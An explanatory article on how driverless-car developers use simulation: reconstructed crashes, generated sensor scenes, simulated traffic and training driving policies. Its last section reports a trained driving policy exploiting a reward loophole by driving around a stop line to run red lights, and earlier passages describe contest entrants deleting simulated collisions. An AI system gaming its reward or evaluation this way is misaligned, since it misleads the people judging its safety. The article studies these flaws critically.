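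The software avoided 32 crashes as the responder, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, say the original drivers may have been distracted, or the reconstructions may be wrong. Police records rarely show where the surrounding traffic was, so the simulations mostly leave it out, even where it might have blocked the car's view. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level every time.

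The comparison was also with people who were in the sample because they had failed to avoid a fatal crash. In a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared the software with a tougher benchmark, a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. Waymo's software prevented a collision in 12 of 16 conflicts, and the model did so in 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. This is a good result because no real person is that attentive, but a lead of two crashes in 16 is slight.

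### Situations that nobody recorded

Crashes of human-driven cars, such as those in police reports from 2008, can't show what a driverless car might do wrong by itself or how people might react to it. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people may misread a driverless car's intentions or behave differently around one.

Varying a scenario helps only with the features that somebody thought to vary. Waymo's staff had practised on a single-lane roundabout and believed they had roundabouts covered, but then one of their cars failed to handle a multi-lane roundabout in Austin, Texas. Changing the speeds and gaps on the first roundabout would not have added a second lane. Waymo built a copy of the multi-lane roundabout at its test site and varied that, but only after the failure in Austin.

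Developers can look for such gaps by checking whether new problems on the road resemble any scenario in their library. Waymo did this before removing its test drivers, using collisions from simulations of moments when a driver had taken over. The check works only for events common enough to occur during testing. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) concludes that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own to judge whether a car is ready.

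Recordings also lack camera and lidar data from the simulated car's new position once it leaves the recorded path. Caesar and colleagues did not correct the mismatch between the recorded sensor data and the car's simulated position. This matters little for a planner that works from a list of objects, but a policy that drives directly from camera images needs a simulator that can generate the missing view.

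## Generating road scenes and sensor data

Developers can generate the missing camera and lidar data from virtual streets that artists build by hand or from real streets that software reconstructs from recordings. They can also use a world model, a learned model that generates what the sensors would pick up next, given the current scene and an action.

### Hand-built streets

Artists first model the roads, buildings, vehicles and people in three dimensions. A graphics engine, much like a video game's, then computes the image that a camera at any position would record. For lidar, the program traces a simulated laser pulse and calculates the distance to the first surface it hits. Because the model already contains each object's identity and position, the program can label every object in an image exactly. The simulated car can also drive anywhere in the model without degrading the image.

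Simulators of this kind offer limited variety. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) report in *Dash2Sim* that CARLA, a well-known example, has eight virtual towns. They argue that hand-made scenarios look and behave less like real roads than scenes taken from real video do. A detector trained on clean simulated tarmac may do worse on a real street with puddles and tar repairs. Researchers call this difference between performance in simulation and on real roads the sim-to-real gap.

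### Reconstructed streets

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, reconstructs a street from a recording of a real drive. The software puts the camera images, the car's path and the tracks of other road users into a single coordinate system. It then represents the street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, a method called 3D Gaussian splatting, and adjusts them until pictures drawn from the blobs match the recorded ones. It can then draw the street from nearby positions where there was no camera. A separate model of the ground and lanes lets the simulator detect collisions and departures from the road.

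The results look very real near the original path, but less so away from it. If the recorded car drove straight past a parked van and the simulated car turns behind it, there is nothing to fit the blobs to, because the far side of the van was never filmed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) lists blur, ghosting, missing regions and floating geometry as the usual symptoms. Pedestrians are also difficult because their bodies change shape as they walk.

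Reconstruction can still supply rare scenes if somebody has filmed them. Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt 4,244 work-zone scenes in 17 American cities from dashcam videos. One moving camera cannot establish absolute size, so they matched the footage to Google Street View images with known positions. They checked the results by replaying each human drive in its rebuilt scene. The real drivers had driven through without incident, so a poor score would probably mean a fault in the reconstruction or the map. This strict test left 2,201 usable scenes.

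Planners did badly in these scenes. PDM-Closed, which scored 93 out of 100 in nuPlan's replayed traffic, scored 53, and three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 33. The scoring penalized leaving the human driver's route more heavily than nuPlan's did, but relaxing that rule raised PDM-Closed's score only to 57.

### The Waymo World Model and OmniDreams

The Waymo World Model, a simulator that Waymo introduced in February 2026, can simulate a street without a recording of it. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further on driving and taught it to produce lidar readings as well as camera images.

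Engineers can control Waymo's model in three ways. They can change the car's driving, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can change the layout, including the lanes, the traffic signals and what other road users do. They can also describe in words the weather, time of day or entire scene they want. Waymo has shown simulations of a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

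Lidar data is hard to generate well because small errors can put objects in the wrong place. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes another driving world model, which stores a lidar scan as an image whose pixels hold distances. The paper reports that a standard technique for making generated images match their instructions often makes the colours too strong. In a lidar image, the same fault moves objects nearer or further away. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely its generated lidar matches real scans.

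NVIDIA has published much more about its own world model, OmniDreams, which generates camera images only. It learned from about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. A simulation runs as follows:

1. The policy sends its planned path to AlpaSim.
2. AlpaSim moves the car and the other road users, and draws a bare sketch of the result, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles.
3. OmniDreams turns the sketch into realistic video, using a text description of the conditions and a memory of recent frames.
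4. The policy receives the new frames and plans again.

The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or about half a second of video. The paths of the car and everyone around it are fixed during that time, in which a car at 30 mph travels 7 metres. Quality also declines as a run gets longer. On a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real video, where lower is better, OmniDreams went from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five. NVIDIA says that runs of several minutes show no "obvious visual collapse", which is consistent with this decline. DeepMind's newer Genie 4 has a related problem. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges that objects and details drift.

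A simulator can be imperfect and still rank policies correctly. Basant and colleagues ran four policies through 501 scenes, first with reconstructed images and then with images from OmniDreams, and the policies ranked in the same order both times. They conclude that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy" for the real world, which seems too strong. Three of the four policies were the same NVIDIA model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to guess. The comparison was also with another simulator, and it counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction already works well. World models are most useful farther from that path. The generated video stayed much more realistic than the reconstructed video there, but there was no real drive to compare it with.

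### Training on generated scenes

Generated scenes can also serve as training data, and experiments have tested this use against baselines. Many dashcam videos show rare events, but only from the front, while NVIDIA's policy Alpamayo R1 takes images from several cameras. Liu and colleagues used OpenLongTail to generate the missing side views. They then trained the policy further on different mixtures of data and tested it in AlpaSim on difficult junctions, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones.

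| Extra training data | Average score (higher is better) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary clips, plus rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Ordinary clips, plus rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Ordinary clips, plus rare clips from NVIDIA and Waymo with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

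Generated side views did nearly as well as real ones, which is useful to anyone with a lot of dashcam footage. But 85% of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.748 came from ordinary clips. The collision rates appear to represent two, zero and one collisions out of 18, so chance could easily explain the differences between the last four rows. Adding Waymo's clips didn't raise the average. Liu and colleagues think this is because NVIDIA's clips included 62 examples of police or workers directing traffic and Waymo's had none.

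The rare events in this experiment were also real. OpenLongTail only filled in what the side cameras would have recorded.

Cheng and colleagues used M4World to generate clips of a rare sight, trucks carrying large trees. From behind, branches almost hide such a truck, and a detector can fail to recognise it as a vehicle. Fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving showed one. The researchers adapted M4World to those clips, generated 500 new ones, and added them to 50,000 real clips used to train a detector. The share of tree-carrying trucks the detector found rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while its score on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7 to 66.8.

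That is a very large effect for 1% more data, but it is based on only 99 labelled boxes, which probably show just a handful of different trucks because such trucks are so scarce. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether repeating the few real clips during training would have helped as much. They also measured detection, not driving, and leave closed-loop tests for future work.

Results for general training data are more mixed. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, noticed that earlier studies had trained detectors on generated data and then on real data, which gave them twice as much training as the baseline. With equal training, real data alone scored 38.4, while real data mixed with the output of five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1, so the generated data added nothing and in some cases did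 harm. The team's own method, which inserts new objects into real videos, raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 with 420 extra samples, but the gain shrank to 0.3 points with twice the training.

Two studies of planning found clearer benefits. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a policy trained on 60,000 real clips predicted driving paths no better than one trained on 39,000 real clips and three times as many generated ones. It therefore took between five and six generated clips to replace each real one. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) reports that one planner's score rose from 84.8 to 87.5 when 100,000 generated samples were added to 85,000 real ones. With only 50,000 generated samples, chosen by the paper's method, the score was 87.2, about the same as with 237,000 from an earlier method. None of these studies tested a car on a road.

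### Appearance, behaviour and frequency

The strongest claim for world models is that they can generate rare road situations, so developers no longer have to wait for them to happen. Waymo says closed-loop simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. To fully replace real experience, the generated scenes would have to look and behave like real ones and occur about as often as they do on real roads.

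World models have made the most progress on appearance, which is nearly enough for some tests. For example, testing whether perception software notices an elephant requires a convincing elephant. Real examples still help. M4World's developers started with a general video generator and trained it on tens of thousands of driving clips. They found that this did not guarantee control over rare objects, so they adapted the model to the few real clips of trucks carrying trees. They could also generate such a truck without further training by pasting a picture of one into the first frame. Both methods depended on someone already knowing that trucks carrying trees were a problem.

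A car's behaviour is harder to get from video. A wind of 50 metres per second, well within a tornado's range, pushes on the side of a car with roughly 9,000 newtons, about as much as the tyres of a two-tonne car can resist on a wet road. Whether the car slides depends on its weight, its tyres and the surface, and a video of a tornado doesn't reliably show any of these. In NVIDIA's system a separate program computes the car's motion, so if that program leaves out wind, the simulated car will stay in its lane however realistic the storm looks.

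A generated crowd can also scatter believably but not as a real crowd would. Footage of a tornado may show drivers fleeing, but people presumably film from where they feel safe, and those drivers were not reacting to a driverless car stopped in front of them. In the standard version of OmniDreams, the paths of other road users come from recordings or a separate traffic model, so making the video more realistic does not improve the realism of their decisions.

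Developers reply that broad pretraining supplies this knowledge. Waymo says that most simulation models in the industry learn only from their own company's road data, while Genie 3 has learned from a far wider range of video and can therefore produce situations that Waymo's fleet has never observed. NVIDIA makes the stronger claim that such models learn how the world behaves, including how pedestrians respond to an approaching vehicle. The argument has some merit, since internet video must contain far more floods, fallen trees and loose animals than any test fleet has encountered, and a model that predicts video well has to pick up some regularities of motion. A driverless car also does not need to drive well in a tornado, provided it recognises one and stops.

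The reply explains why a generated scene might be right, but a developer still has to check that it is. The natural check would be to hold back recordings of rare events, generate the same situations, and compare what people and vehicles did. Neither Waymo's announcement nor the OmniDreams report includes such a test. Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, that better-looking video does not necessarily lead to safer closed-loop driving.

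In May 2026, three months after Waymo showed its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, it recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid standing water, according to 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*. This is only weak evidence against world models, since Waymo may not have trained or tested the recalled software on such scenes. But it does show that a company can generate scenes of a hazard before its cars can handle that hazard reliably.

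Frequency gets less attention, partly because developers distort it on purpose. Basant and colleagues gave extra weight to rare weather, construction and vulnerable road users when training OmniDreams, and cut back on repetitive motorway driving. This is sensible for training but can mislead when comparing driving policies. Suppose policy A crashes in 1 in 1,000 ordinary scenes and 1 in 10 floods, while policy B crashes in 2 in 1,000 ordinary scenes and 1 in 100 floods. If half the generated scenes are floods, A crashes about eight times as often as B. If one real scene in 10,000 is a flood, B crashes about twice as often as A. As with simulated cut-ins, engineers can correct for this only if they know the real frequencies, which are hardest to measure for the rarest events.

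## Simulating other road users

The people moving through a generated street are probably the hardest part of a driving simulator to get right. Engineers can measure how a car brakes on wet tarmac and expect the same result each time. But a pedestrian at the kerb might be waiting to cross or waiting for a taxi, and they can't tell which from her position and speed. If she does want to cross, she will probably watch whether the approaching car slows down, so her movements depend on the car's and a simulator can't fix them in advance.

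Driving customs also differ between cities. In Pittsburgh, drivers at a light that has just turned green often let the first oncoming car turn left ahead of them. This is against traffic law, but so common that Americans call it the Pittsburgh left. A driverless car trained among simulated Pittsburgh drivers might predict that drivers in Boston will do the same. Waymo can simulate an area where it has never driven by loading a map and using its data from elsewhere to estimate how people there might behave. This lets engineers start early, but the estimate will miss any custom that nobody has recorded.

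### A driver in one formula

The old car-following formula that did well in nuPlan's closed-loop tests, and also controlled the reacting traffic there, is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and the difference between their speeds:

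$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | The car's speed | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| Δ*v* | How much faster it is going than the car in front | 2 m/s |
| *s* | The gap between the two cars | 24 m |
| *v*₀ | The speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) |
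| *s*₀ | The gap the driver leaves in standing traffic | 2 m |
| *T* | The time gap the driver tries to keep | 1.6 s |
| *a* | The driver's maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| *b* | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| *δ* | How sharply acceleration fades near *v*₀ | 4 |
| *s*\* | The gap the driver wants at this moment | Calculated below |

The first two terms of the acceleration push the car towards its preferred speed. The third term makes it brake and grows quickly as the actual gap falls below the desired one.

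The example is the braking case from log replay, one second after the car in front starts to slow. The desired gap is 2 + 32 + 18.1, or about 52 metres, more than twice the real one. The acceleration is therefore

$$0.73\left[1 - 0.6^4 - \left(\frac{52.1}{24}\right)^2\right] \approx -2.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This is firm braking, close to the 3 m/s² assumed earlier for an attentive driver. On an empty road, the same driver would speed up at about 0.6 m/s².

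Using these values and varying only the time gap *T* along the road, Treiber and colleagues reproduced the main kinds of jam they had observed. They could leave out a lot because they were studying jams. Their road has one lane, so nobody changes lanes or cuts in, and all their drivers are identical. These drivers react instantly, are never distracted, and by design never hit the car in front. The formula also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, and it can't represent two drivers who are unsure which of them should go first.

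### Traffic that always gives way

These omissions can make a bad driver look good. In the earlier example, a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of another while travelling 5 m/s slower, which leaves most people too little time to react. A driver with no reaction delay needs to brake at only 2.5 m/s² to avoid contact. For a follower at 20 m/s, the IDM gives a deceleration of about 180 m/s², roughly 20 times what tyres can deliver. A simulator would have to cap that figure, but even with a realistic cap, the follower brakes in time and the reckless cut-in causes no collision.

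*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes IDM drivers as "overly accommodating", while replayed drivers seem too aggressive because they never give way. Sun and colleagues warn that driving benchmarks can contain an implicit "others always yield" bias. In such a benchmark, a planner may accelerate where it should have given way and still avoid a simulated crash.

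They add that scores on such benchmarks quickly reach or pass the human level, which hides dangerous failures. For example, the best planner in nuPlan clearly beat the recorded human driver only when IDM controlled the other cars.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

Developers can instead train a model to behave like the people in recordings. One widely used design, SMART, works much like a language model. It divides movement into half-second pieces, such as "straight on at this speed" or "slow and bear left", and learns to predict each road user's next piece from the map, the traffic lights and what everyone has just done. To run a simulation, the model gives each possible piece a probability, uses those probabilities to pick one at random for every road user, moves them all, and repeats. Because the picks are random, traffic at the same junction develops differently each time.

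Training on recordings has the same weakness here as it had for nuPlan's planners. Small errors add up until a car is somewhere no recorded driver went, where the model has no good example to follow.

In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) therefore trained SMART further inside the simulation. They ran each scene several times, measured how much each run added to the realism of the group, and made the choices in the better runs more likely. They did not reward the model simply for staying near the recorded path. A simulated driver in a dangerous position should deal with the danger, and swerving back to the real driver's position would be less realistic.

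### The Sim Agents Challenge

Ahmadi and colleagues took their measure of realism from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest that Waymo started in 2023. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but still scores new entries.

Each test scene gives the entrant a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The entrant's model must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The contest compares these with what really happened, originally on nine measures: four of speed, turning and acceleration, three of distance and collisions between road users, and two of position on the road. A measure of running red lights came later. The score is

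$$R=\sum_{d} w_d\left[\prod_{(i,t)}P_{d,i}(k_{d,i,t})\right]^{1/n}$$

Here *d* is a measure, such as speed, and *w* is its weight. The program sorts the simulated values for road user *i* into bins, and *P* is the share of them in bin *k*, the bin that holds the real value at time *t*. The expression in brackets is the geometric mean, a type of average, of *P* over all *n* combinations of road user and time. If a real driver's speed falls in a bin with 40% of the simulated speeds at one moment and 10% at another, the two moments together score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2.

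A model scores well if it often does what the real person did, even if at different moments. Because the score ignores timing, even an exact copy of the real drive gets less than 1. For example, when a driver slows down for a junction, their speeds fall into several bins rather than one.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists results under the 2025 scoring. If every road user keeps going at the same speed and in the same direction, the score is 0.399. A version of SMART scores 0.786 and real behaviour scores 0.833, so the model covers nearly 90% of the distance between the two. The top results are very close. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own model, against 0.7861 and 0.7856 for its nearest rivals. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives 0.653 for SUMO, a traditional traffic simulator with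 hand-written rules. This is better than one might expect, although it was under the 2024 scoring.

A high score shows that, for eight seconds in mostly ordinary traffic, simulated people have about the same speeds, spacing and road position as real ones. Such simulations are much better than log replay or the IDM for many tests. But a developer needs to know how people would react to a new policy, and the contest doesn't test that directly. Entrants simulate the driverless car as well as everyone around it, so their road users are never tested with somebody else's driving software. Montali and colleagues suggest adding such a test. The contest also leaves out anyone who was not visible at the start, so it can't include a child running out from behind a parked van.

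The contest's measure of realism can also conflict with safe driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that one driving model scored higher for realism than another (0.755 against 0.725) but caused more collisions. Real drivers rarely crash, so the extra collisions were themselves unrealistic, but the model's good marks on other measures evidently made up for them. Ahmadi and colleagues accept that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure, rather than because simulated traffic is now nearly as good as it can be.

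### Rare acts hardly affect the score

If one scene in 1,000 contained a driver who ran a red light at full speed, a traffic model that never produced such a driver would lose little in the contest. The contest averages over scenes, and a good model scores about 0.8 on a typical one. Even a score of zero on the red-light scene would lower the model's average by only 0.0008, which is less than the gap between first and third place. But a taxi passes through about 2,000 nine-second scenes in five hours of driving, so it would meet about two such drivers.

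Some entrants in 2023 went further and removed collisions on purpose. One discarded simulated futures in which road users collided, and another searched for combinations of paths that never crossed. People tend to prefer such simulations, but Montali and colleagues object that real drivers are sometimes distracted and that a poor planner should crash into some of them. Deleting collisions that the driverless car caused would also make it look safer than it was.

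The contest's training data has nearly 487,000 recorded scenes, but Montali and colleagues say few of them show the rarer kinds of driving. They suggest searching for more near misses and collisions. Waymo supplements its own miles with government crash records and with naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers record volunteers' everyday driving. Crash records are a good source of reckless acts, but they leave out the times when someone did the same thing without crashing, so they can't show how often people do it.

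Another approach is to give each simulated driver adjustable settings. Lu and colleagues built a model with settings for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Raising the safety setting made drivers leave more space and give way more often. But when the researchers set an early version for lower speeds, 76% of its road users almost stopped. The final version mostly avoided this problem and scored 0.715 for realism. An engineer could use such settings to fill a junction with impatient drivers, but would still have to estimate how many impatient drivers a real junction has.

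### Road users who follow instructions

Language models can simulate behaviour that is almost absent from the recordings. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SemanticPlan, a test in which simulated people in the street follow written instructions. Its scenes include a pedestrian chasing a hat, a drunk staggering into the road, a slow wedding convoy, and farmers drying crops on half the carriageway, a local custom that a car trained in Phoenix would not have encountered.

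The researchers' annotators began with about 80 unusual situations from their own driving experience and kept the 50 or so they could simulate. They placed these situations on real nuPlan streets to make more than 230 scenarios. Every two seconds, a model that handles text and images receives a person's instructions, a description of the surroundings and a picture of the scene. It outputs a direction, a speed and sometimes an action, such as picking up a parcel or waving at a car. A second model, trained on recordings of pedestrians, turns this output into a natural walking path.

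Gu and colleagues tested existing planners without training them on these scenes. The overall score increases with progress, but a run scores zero if the planner causes a collision.

| Planner | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid, which combines rules with a neural network | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM-Closed | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| IDM | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| Diffusion Planner, a neural network | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |

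PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 in nuPlan's replayed traffic. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two scoring rules differ, but causing fewer crashes clearly mattered more here than making more progress. The neural network made the most progress of any planner tested but had one of the worst safety scores.

However, these pedestrians did not react to the planners. Running the language model live is slow, so for this part of the test the researchers generated the pedestrians' movements in advance and replayed them. Vehicles followed the IDM. A separate set of scenarios, which covered matters such as when to honk, did simulate road users live, and evaluating one simple planner on it took 15 hours instead of an hour and a half.

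It is also unclear how closely the instructed people resemble real ones. They followed their instructions 89% of the time in situations where a program could check the outcome, but that figure doesn't measure realism. They also moved at about 2 metres per second on average, twice the speed of pedestrians in the nuPlan recordings. Some of this difference is reasonable, since someone chasing a hat would run. SemanticPlan is probably best used as a source of situations that a planner should handle safely, and is much less useful for estimating how often the planner would crash.

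### People who learn how the car behaves

All these models treat human behaviour as fixed, but people adapt to driverless cars once they have some experience of them. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted that more pedestrians would step in front of a driverless car if it was almost certain to stop. Stepping in front of a human driver is risky, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. The same reasoning applies to a driver who wants to cut in.

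Members of the public have tested driverless cars or obstructed them. The New York Times reported in December 2018 that people had attacked Waymo's test vans nearly two dozen times in Chandler, Arizona, over two years. In one incident, a man drove his Jeep straight at a van until the van stopped. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco showed that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a Waymo or Cruise car until somebody removed the cone, and they published videos encouraging others to try.

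Such cases show that some people change their behaviour, but not how much ordinary traffic changes. A commuter who has noticed that Waymo's cars always let her in may matter more than an activist with a cone, because she could take advantage of this every day and tell her friends. Adaptation could also make driving easier, if people come to rely on driverless cars to stop at red lights and signal properly.

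In either case, a simulator fitted to earlier behaviour goes out of date. Suppose drivers in the recordings cut into 2% of the gaps in front of a driverless car, but later, as they gain experience with the car, they cut into 5%. The simulator will keep producing 2% until somebody collects new recordings and retrains it. Waymo says that it constantly refreshes its simulations with fleet data, and cites the spread of electric scooters as a change it needed to capture. This works for changes that have already happened, but if Waymo wants to test a more assertive version of its software, its recordings only show how people treated the more timid one.

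Go has no real equivalent to the problem of simulating other road users, although an opponent can play in a way that a program has never seen. Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016 after a move so unexpected that the program responded badly. Later, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games with strategies that would lose to a human amateur. Training against itself had therefore left KataGo with serious gaps, even though Go has fixed rules.

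But each of those surprising moves put one stone on an empty point of a 361-point board, and the opponent then waited for its turn. KataGo's simulator could already represent the attack exactly, so its developers could reproduce the lost games and train on them. Before a driving simulator could include the cones in San Francisco, engineers had to add an action that nobody had modelled, work out what the sensors would detect with a cone on the bonnet, and estimate how many people would copy the idea.

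## Training a driver inside simulation

Developers can use a simulator to test a driving policy made some other way, or to train one by trial and error. AlphaZero learned the second way, from simulated games. Driverless car companies used their simulated miles mostly for testing, at least until the early 2020s, and had hardly tried AlphaZero's method, so their delays don't show that it fails on roads.

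### Testing came first

In 2017 Waymo's engineers changed the driving software by hand and ran it in Carcraft to see whether it had improved. When the company's researchers tried to train a whole driving policy, they started from recordings of human driving. ChauffeurNet, a Waymo project from 2018, had about 30 million recorded examples. These were not enough, so the researchers added artificial examples in which the car had strayed out of position.

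Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program tries actions, and a numerical reward makes the more successful ones more likely. As late as 2022, in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, believed they were the first to combine reinforcement learning with imitation on a large amount of real driving data. This was research, and Waymo's taxis may not have used the method. Waymo now describes simulation with reacting traffic as essential for "unlocking powerful techniques like Reinforcement Learning", but doesn't give a figure for how much of its driving policy comes from such training.

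Imitation is still the dominant way to train policies that work directly from sensor data, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe as imitation on up to hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, followed by fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning in a simulator is one of several ways to do the fine-tuning.

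A few companies say they have gone further. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, has built reinforcement learning among many simulated road users into its product. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trucks that learn from 7 million miles of expert driving and from simulated traffic trained by self-play. To create conflicts, PlusAI might order 60% of the simulated vehicles to change lanes at once. PlusAI also claims that its driving safety is "now moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash figures to support this.

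### Why small errors compound

In the simplest kind of imitation learning, a program adjusts a neural network until the network outputs the action that the human driver took in each recorded situation. When the network drives, small errors can add up, as with nuPlan's planners, until the car is in a situation that no recording covers, where another mistake is more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, and a step costs at most 1 if the driver does something wrong. In situations that the expert encounters, the copy chooses the wrong action a fraction *ε* of the time. If *J* is the expected total cost of a drive, *π* the copy and *π*\* the expert, then

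$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In a ten-second drive with ten decisions a second, *T* is 100. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the copy would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps, but the bound allows up to 10.

In the worst case, the copy has a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and otherwise makes none in familiar situations, which averages out at 1 in 1,000 over a 100-step drive. If it makes that mistake, it never recovers and gets all 100 steps wrong, so it makes 10 mistakes per drive on average. For a drive twice as long, with the same error rate, the bound is 40. Real driving is usually more forgiving, since a car that is 5 centimetres off its line is still in a familiar situation.

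The remedy is to let the learner drive during training. In a method called DAgger, an expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *uTε*, plus a constant, where *ε* is now the error rate in situations that the learners themselves reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

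If the expert can correct a mistake at once, *u* is about 1 and *uTε* is back to 0.1. But if the car has pulled out in front of a lorry, no expert can undo the mistake, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger therefore works well against drifting, but much less well against mistakes that are immediately dangerous.

Ross and colleagues trained a driver in a kart-racing video game by letting it drive while half-trained and recording what it should have done. Doing this on a real road would mean letting a car wander towards the kerb, which is a strong reason to do it in a simulator.

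### A simple reward and its loopholes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, but somebody has to write the reward. Lu and colleagues used a very simple one:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here *d*<sub>car</sub> is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and *d*<sub>edge</sub> is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the second term between −2 and 0. The car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge, so it loses 0.6 points if it passes a van with 40 centimetres to spare. A car that stops in an empty lane and stays there gets 0, the highest possible score.

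The researchers trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. They compared training by imitation, training with this reward, and a mixture of the two, and counted collisions and departures from the road as failures.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
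| Imitation of recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The policy trained only on the reward covered 71% of the distance the human driver did, because the reward had no term for making progress. Driving slowly did not make it safe. In one scene, it slowed down in a junction and was hit from behind.

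The mixture was clearly best in the hardest scenes, where good recordings are scarce. Across all scenes, it did no better than imitation with practice. Adding a small reward for progress got the car moving again with little loss of safety, but a large reward made it more dangerous.

The other road users in these tests were replayed, so the failure rates include some false alarms. The researchers classified 40 failures of the mixed policy, and in 15 of them a replayed road user ran into the car.

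A policy's crash rate can also fall because it is driving less. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a policy whose collision rate fell sharply, to between 31% and 48%, when researchers replaced its exact view of the simulated road with a rougher one. Most of the apparent improvement came from shorter, more timid drives.

Rewards can also have loopholes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lanes entering the junction, so the policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the light without penalty.

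The researchers examined 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the rest occurred because the simulator used for testing, unlike the other one, also penalised cars that had crossed the line legally but were not fully inside the junction when the light changed.

The policy also ignored rules that had no reward attached. It had learned to avoid collisions, but it was not rewarded for giving way at stop lines. When the researchers hid the stop lines in 63 test scenes, its behaviour changed in one of them. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, it stopped 14% of the time, drove past behind the pedestrian 71% of the time, and cut across in front 15% of the time.

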